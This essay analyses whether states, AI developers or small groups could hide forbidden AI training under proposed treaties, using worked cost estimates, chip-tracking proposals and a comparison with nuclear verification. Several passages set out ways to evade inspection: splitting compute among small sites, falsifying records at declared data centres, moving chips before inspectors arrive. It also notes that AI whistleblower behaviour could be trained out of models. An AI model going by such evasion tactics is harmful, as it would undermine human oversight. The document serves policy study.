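If AI systems do more of the research, fewer humans need to know about it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

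Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude models investigated how staff did each kind of task and then rated how automated it was, so Anthropic's product was evaluating itself. The size of the index's rise over six months matters more for secrecy than its exact value.

Suppose an AI project needs 500 informed people and automation reduces that number by the share of work that AI leads. If AI leads 26% of the work, 370 people remain, and the chance of a leak within two years in the earlier example falls from 63% to 52%. If AI leads 90%, 50 people remain and the chance falls to 10%. Automation at the August level would therefore help a covert project only modestly, but another few years of progress could remove most of this part of the penalty.

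One reason to doubt the calculation is that companies may use automation to do more research with the same staff. A covert project short of chips has less to gain from doing more research and more reason to keep its team small.

Another is that AI still can't replace whole employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met its standard for an employee. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation of AI research, but is less sure how much this will speed up AI progress.

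Human supervisors would still have to know the project's purpose, though there might be few of them. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of Claude's work each week for closer checking and passes about 50 to human reviewers. A reckless government could use even fewer reviewers.

Automation leaves people with mostly physical jobs, such as pouring concrete, laying power cables, installing servers and replacing failed parts. Someone also has to order and pay for all of it. The RAND study lists these workers among the potential witnesses to an undeclared data centre. Security staff would remain too, and a project that relied on AI agents might need more of them. But a project that used part of a known data centre would need hardly any new construction. Automation therefore favours cheating at known sites, where inspectors can at least interview the remaining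 staff.

The RAND study also raises the idea of AI whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

### What happened to states that were caught

A state caught hiding a project can lose the project and be punished as well, and both have happened to states with secret nuclear programmes. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. In about 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant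 at Fordow. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing UN weapons inspectors.

MIRI's draft would apply the same tools to AI. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than many leading models used in 2025, and requires every cluster larger than 16 H100e to be at a site that inspectors monitor. A council led by the United States and China could order a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions. If these failed, members could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government that acted would have to state publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

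Scher and colleagues put the use of force in the text of their proposed agreement because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. No nuclear treaty goes this far. The IAEA can only report a violator to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

The main difficulty is that the countries most able to hide a large AI project are the United States and China. Bombing either would risk nuclear war, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them. Sanctions on either would also hurt whoever imposed them. Whatever a treaty says, a large AI power may therefore expect a smaller loss than Iran did, because the likely loss is the punishment multiplied by the chance that anyone carries it out. The draft's threats against a small country are about as credible as threats over a nuclear programme.

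### Assets that can be moved and sold

Chips change the other part of the loss. Suppose that two governments each hide something worth $3.1 billion and each has a 30% chance of discovery. One owns an enrichment complex, which is worthless after discovery because enemies will destroy it or force its owner to dismantle it. The other owns 100,000 H100 chips, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each that Scher and colleagues' figures imply. It hears of the suspicion in time, moves the chips and sells them for half of what it paid. The expected losses are:

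*Enrichment complex: 0.30 × $3.1 billion ≈ $0.93 billion*

*Chips: 0.30 × ($3.1 billion − $1.55 billion) ≈ $0.47 billion*

The owner of the chips expects to lose only half as much from the same chance of discovery, so inspectors would need a 60% chance of finding the chips to deter both governments equally. In general, if the owner can recover a share *r* of the price, the chance of discovery has to rise from *q* to *q* / (1 − *r*). If the owner can recover more than 70%, even certain discovery would cost it less than a 30% chance of discovery would cost the owner of the complex.

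Half price may be too low an estimate, given the black market that CNAS documented, though older chips would fetch less and selling 100,000 at once would push prices down. The government might not need to sell the chips at all, because it could use them in its own lawful data centres.

Punishment makes the relative difference smaller. If discovery also brought sanctions costing $10 billion, the expected losses would be about $3.9 billion for the complex and $3.5 billion for the chips, a gap of only 12%. So the ease of reselling chips matters most when punishment is weak or unlikely, as it may be for the largest AI powers.

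Nuclear material can also be moved. After the strikes of June 2025, IAEA inspectors could no longer confirm the location of Iran's roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would fit in a few vehicles. But Iran couldn't openly sell it or pass it off as an ordinary business asset.

Moving 100,000 chips takes longer. They would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kg each. That is about 1,600 tonnes, or about 80 loads for a 20-tonne lorry, not counting racks and cables. MIRI's draft gives a suspected country 24 hours to let inspectors in, during which officials from another member state may search vehicles leaving the site. Members would also need approval for any transfer of chips and have to give 14 days' notice. If these rules worked, inspectors could seize the chips and the owner would recover nothing.

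But the 24 hours begin only when the treaty's council calls an inspection, which requires consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site, or delay the decision long enough to empty the site.

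## Three hidden projects worked through

The size of each penalty depends on who is hiding the project and what they want to build. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers three kinds of violator: a secret national project, an established AI company, and rogue researchers with few resources. The table compares the penalties for one invented project of each kind with those for a government that hides a small centrifuge plant. The bottom row names the penalty that limits each project most.

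| Penalty | Small group, old model | State, 500,000 H100e at undeclared sites | Developer, declared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase premium | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Siting and burying | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Suppressing signatures | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Working small or slowly | About the same | Larger | Smaller |
| Keeping people quiet | About the same | Larger | Larger |
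| Loss if caught | Larger | Smaller | About the same |
| Binding penalty | Working small, until methods improve | Working small | Keeping people quiet |

### A small group and an old model

Suppose a dozen people want a model as capable as the best of 2024 and start training it in 2027. The most powerful models of 2024 took around 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the group needs less because methods have improved in the three years since. It has 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep at an unmonitored site. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, and the group gets 40% of that.

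| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed in 2027 | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²² | 12 weeks |
| 10× | 10²² | 18 days |

These times are optimistic because they leave out failed runs, and some of the improvement in methods may work only in larger runs. But the group could also buy more chips. At about $31,000 each, 16 chips cost half a million dollars and 100 cost $3.1 million, so even a large black-market premium would not stop a well-funded group.

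Hiding the chips is easy. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Sixteen chips draw roughly 16 kW, about half as much as a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, and unlike the plant they leave no uranium behind.

The group might not have to hide its 12-week run. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set explicit compute limits, and the run would be under every limit in three of them. Only MIRI's draft, which requires monitoring of training runs from 10²² FLOP, would apply to it. Even so, Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e. They expect few loose chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the larger clusters, and count on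 whistleblowers to help find new ones.

Punishment threatens the group more than it would a government, because police can arrest a dozen private citizens without a treaty council's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives a speculative estimate that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. Most people obey such laws, but a treaty that has to stop everyone would fail if one group in a hundred broke them.

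The group's main constraint is its small number of chips, and that constraint weakens every year. The group also has little reason to train a model, since it could download an open one from 2025 or 2026 that is at least as good as any it could train itself. Secret training makes sense mainly if the group wants a skill that developers deliberately left out of their open models.

### A state with 500,000 H100e

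Hiding 500,000 H100e is harder for a government than hiding centrifuges, mostly because the chips use about 425 MW of power. The government could put a site under a hydroelectric dam or divide the chips among smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, that nobody is trying to hide. They base that figure on one piece of software, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. To stay below 10 MW, the government would need more than 50 sites. If each site had only 1,000 H100e, it would need 500 sites. These would be hard to tell apart from the thousands of ordinary data centres of that size, but far worse for training. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide, though they can't rule out a hidden one.

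So the government can solve much of the visibility problem with money, but it would still have few chips, because its rivals would notice if it took many more. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of how many it could take.

### How many chips could a state divert?

The estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, then develop AI slowly and openly under a set of rules called Plan A. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

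The method starts from chips instead of buildings. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and could send auditors to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit. Developing the monitoring equipment for those sites would take a year or two.

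The group then asks how much compute China could keep out of this system if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Assuming both sides act competently, it gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American agencies might well have strong suspicions. The 1.5% of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as untraceable is near the top of this range.

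By the start of 2029, the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world. That would mean growth of about 2.2× a year from the end of 2025, somewhat slower than the recent rate of 2.6×. About half of the chips do AI research and development, and the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The gap in research compute is therefore

*(200 million × ½) ÷ 500,000 = 200*

The gap varies a great deal over the range of the estimate:

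| Share of world compute | Hidden H100e | Gap in research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 500× |
| 0.25% (the scenario) | 500,000 | 200× |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 67× |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 36× |

The third row is there because readers of the analysis reported a median of 1.5 million H100e, three times the amount in the scenario. A member of the group replied that this figure doesn't yet allow for the chance of detection.

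The 200-fold gap is between the hidden project and all the world's AI research combined. Plan A has dozens of companies at the frontier. If 20 of them shared the research compute equally, each would have 5 million H100e, only ten times as much as the hidden project. So the 200-fold gap is a fair measure of how much faster the rest of the world can develop new methods, but it exaggerates how much larger a model any one company can train.

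The group's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists covert projects as an area where team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. They expect more work to improve the analysis a lot.

### Methods leak and chips do not

The main objection to the estimate is that a hidden project can read everyone else's research. Plan A makes this easier by requiring companies to publish all their AI research. The group answers that methods spread to hidden projects but compute does not, so Plan A lets the world's compute grow while regulators hold back improvements in methods.

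A rough calculation shows how much depends on that restraint. A project with a 200th of the world's research compute can do what the whole world could do at the start once methods have become 200 times as efficient. If methods improve *r*-fold a year and the project can use all the improvements, this takes

*ln 200 ÷ ln r years*

If methods improve 6× a year, the project reaches the starting level in about three years, and at 2× it takes under eight. For the gap to last ten years, methods could improve by no more than 1.7× a year, slower than the low end of the range Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives for today. Gaining a decisive advantage would take longer, because the project would have to go beyond the starting level. But the group's estimate of more than a decade depends on regulators slowing research considerably.

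Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that governments could do much to slow progress in methods. One expected them to slow it by a factor of two at most, with the bolder companies and countries coming out ahead. If a 6× yearly improvement slowed to half that pace, it would be about 2.4× a year, and the 200-fold gap would close in about six years. The same reader preferred destroying the chip factories and the machines that supply them, reasoning that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas.

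Another reader thought researchers would probably discover and publish a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, limits on big data centres would not be enough, and governments should restrict publication, as the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. A further commenter pointed out a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a method, and either could use it in secret.

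The authors accept part of this criticism. According to one commenter, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed on a podcast that regulation, rather than openness alone, has to do most of the slowing. The authors also argue that the public needs to see the research to judge how safe it is.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100e to develop. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e could run plenty of experiments of that size by itself. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and a 200-fold gap in compute would make it harder to test them at scale.

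### Would a state try?

Some readers thought the scenario gave too much weight to covert projects. One argued that two governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would not want to break it. The same reader estimated a more than 70% chance that spies would find a covert project, and thought other countries would then probably bomb it. One reply was that fear doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because each government would gain an advantage from an AI slightly more powerful than the treaty allowed. If they thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and be tempted to exceed that.

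The same reader believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a covert project that takes ten years would have to acquire its chips twice, and the second time it would have to get them past the auditors in the factories. The purchase premium, small at first for a country with a large stock of chips, would then become one of the project's biggest problems.

A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little strategic advantage in Plan A, the group says, because lawful compute keeps growing. It might give a large one if the world had dismantled its chip industry and stopped developing AI. The group imagines such a world in 2040, where talks on restarting AI are still deadlocked and a covert project has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The group doesn't think it's obvious which world is safer.

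Plan A's large stock of lawful chips is also a risk. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the plan, calls it "dry tinder" because companies or governments could quickly redirect it if the deal broke down. A hidden project that had built a smarter model than anyone else's could also run that model on chips seized from lawful data centres.

In the scenario, everyone is confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors. Even without them, the group thinks a project of this size would very likely be discovered, but it is less sure. Lie detectors would need to improve a lot, since scientists have not established that the polygraph tests American intelligence agencies use are reliable for screening.

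### A forbidden run in a known data centre

In this example, a developer owns a data centre that inspectors know about and uses 3,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden 75-day training run. The developer needs no new building, chips or power supply, but it has to falsify the site's records. Inspectors could not yet rely on technical checks to catch the false records.

The nuclear record suggests that cheaters should avoid inspected sites, since nobody is known to have diverted a bomb's worth of material from one. Iraq started a crash programme in 1990 to do this with inspected reactor fuel, but the Gulf War stopped it. With AI, cheaters may do better to use inspected sites. In the earlier example, an operator hid a quarter of its real capacity by understating how well its engineers used the chips. A government that got its companies to do this could gather 500,000 H100e of hidden capacity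 from declared data centres with 2 million, without having to hide any buildings or power use.

However, a developer acting alone risks a lot for a small run. If inspectors shut down the whole site, chips worth about $3.1 billion stop earning money, although the forbidden run used only about $93 million worth of them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown the reliable last resort at monitored sites because the operator can cut power to every chip from one place.

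People are the developer's main problem. A large training run may involve a couple of hundred staff, and inspectors already have a reason to be in the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests several ways to use this:

- Full-time auditors could work at the riskiest companies, as inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.
- AI systems could search a company's code for forbidden research and report only violations to the inspectors.
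- Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way.
- Informants could receive a share of any fine. The US financial regulator pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

At those rates, a $1 billion fine would earn an informant $100 million to $300 million, more than almost any salary the company could offer for silence. The reward works only if the government wants to catch the company. If the government is part of the scheme, it can threaten anyone who talks, and it won't fine the company.

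The developer also has to be careful how it uses the result. Most companies want to sell their models, and inspectors who test those models could notice an improvement that no declared run explains. But the developer could say it had found a better method, which would be hard to disprove in a field where methods improve several-fold a year. That excuse wouldn't work if the treaty also banned research on better methods.

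### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Inspectors would need different tools for the three projects and would have to decide where to focus. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, and Plan A is based on much the same judgement.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the fullest account of why. They divide the inspectors' work into preventing misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips reach monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first. Tracking new chips remains much more feasible, because they all come from very few factories, which inspectors can watch. If tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden sites only once, when the treaty begins.

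That one search could still decide whether the treaty works. Epoch AI has not matched 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to a company, and it attributes 1.1 million of the unmatched chips to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to trace most of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, and twice the size of the state's project.

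Inspectors could make the search easier by starting early. The AI Futures Project assumes that a cheating government begins diverting chips a year before the deal, so a registry that began on the day of signing would miss those chips. Inspectors could also begin with the largest sites. In one version of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, governments declare all data centres above 100,000 H100e within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30.

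According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could also start looking for suspicious payments for chips and data centre equipment within a year.

Chip tracking is probably the better investment against a state, whose project needs hundreds of thousands of chips. It does nothing to stop a developer from misusing chips that inspectors already know about, and little to stop a group with 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips determines whether verification succeeds, but they don't recommend concentrating research on that search, because progress there may be harder.

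### Is the nuclear analogy worth keeping?

People who work on AI policy compare AI with nuclear weapons more than with anything else. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear experience. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that the comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others, and worries that it is leading to the wrong policies.

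A commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear analogy as a basis for governing AI. It argues that AI has no excludable input or binary value and is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and the technology's most important use is in weapons, while most uses of AI are commercial. The commentary favours copying bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

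AI's generality also makes a hidden AI project easier to disguise than a hidden enrichment plant, so this part of the argument fits the three examples well. But standards bodies depend on honest reporting by their members, so they would not find any of the three projects. AI Frontiers' proposal makes sense if hidden AI projects aren't dangerous enough to need finding. People who fear superintelligence disagree with AI Frontiers more about the danger than about the analogy.

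Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, criticizes the analogy but wants to keep part of it. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Gibbons quotes, he and Christopher David LaRoche argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public. But in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) writes that AI researchers can learn a lot from how states have verified nuclear agreements.

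Panda and McKeon point out that people writing about AI often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. Arms control treaties let rival states check that they are keeping their promises to each other, sometimes with very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance, as with the network of stations that detects nuclear tests.

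This distinction affects how far the nuclear record applies to the examples. The developer in its declared data centre resembles a company under IAEA inspection. A hidden American or Chinese project would be closer to a breach of an arms control agreement, because it would break a promise between rivals. But nearly all the evidence on the costs of hiding comes from countries such as Iraq, Iran and Libya, which were under IAEA inspection and much weaker than the states trying to stop them.

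Panda and McKeon also warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than international agreements. A national regulator could deal with the small group and the rogue developer without a treaty, but it would be no use against its own government.

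Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". The borrowed methods include ways to think about what inspectors can observe, what else they learn in the process, and how much doubt governments will accept. The strategy doesn't carry over because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win, and a country that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has no such reason for restraint.

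Daley's own example is therefore more modest than a ban. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but could still train what they liked. A developer could run the same training lawfully by declaring it, so hiding it would make sense only if surprise justified the effort. Daley thinks a country that expects to fall behind might welcome such a deal, while one that expects a decisive lead would have no incentive to join.
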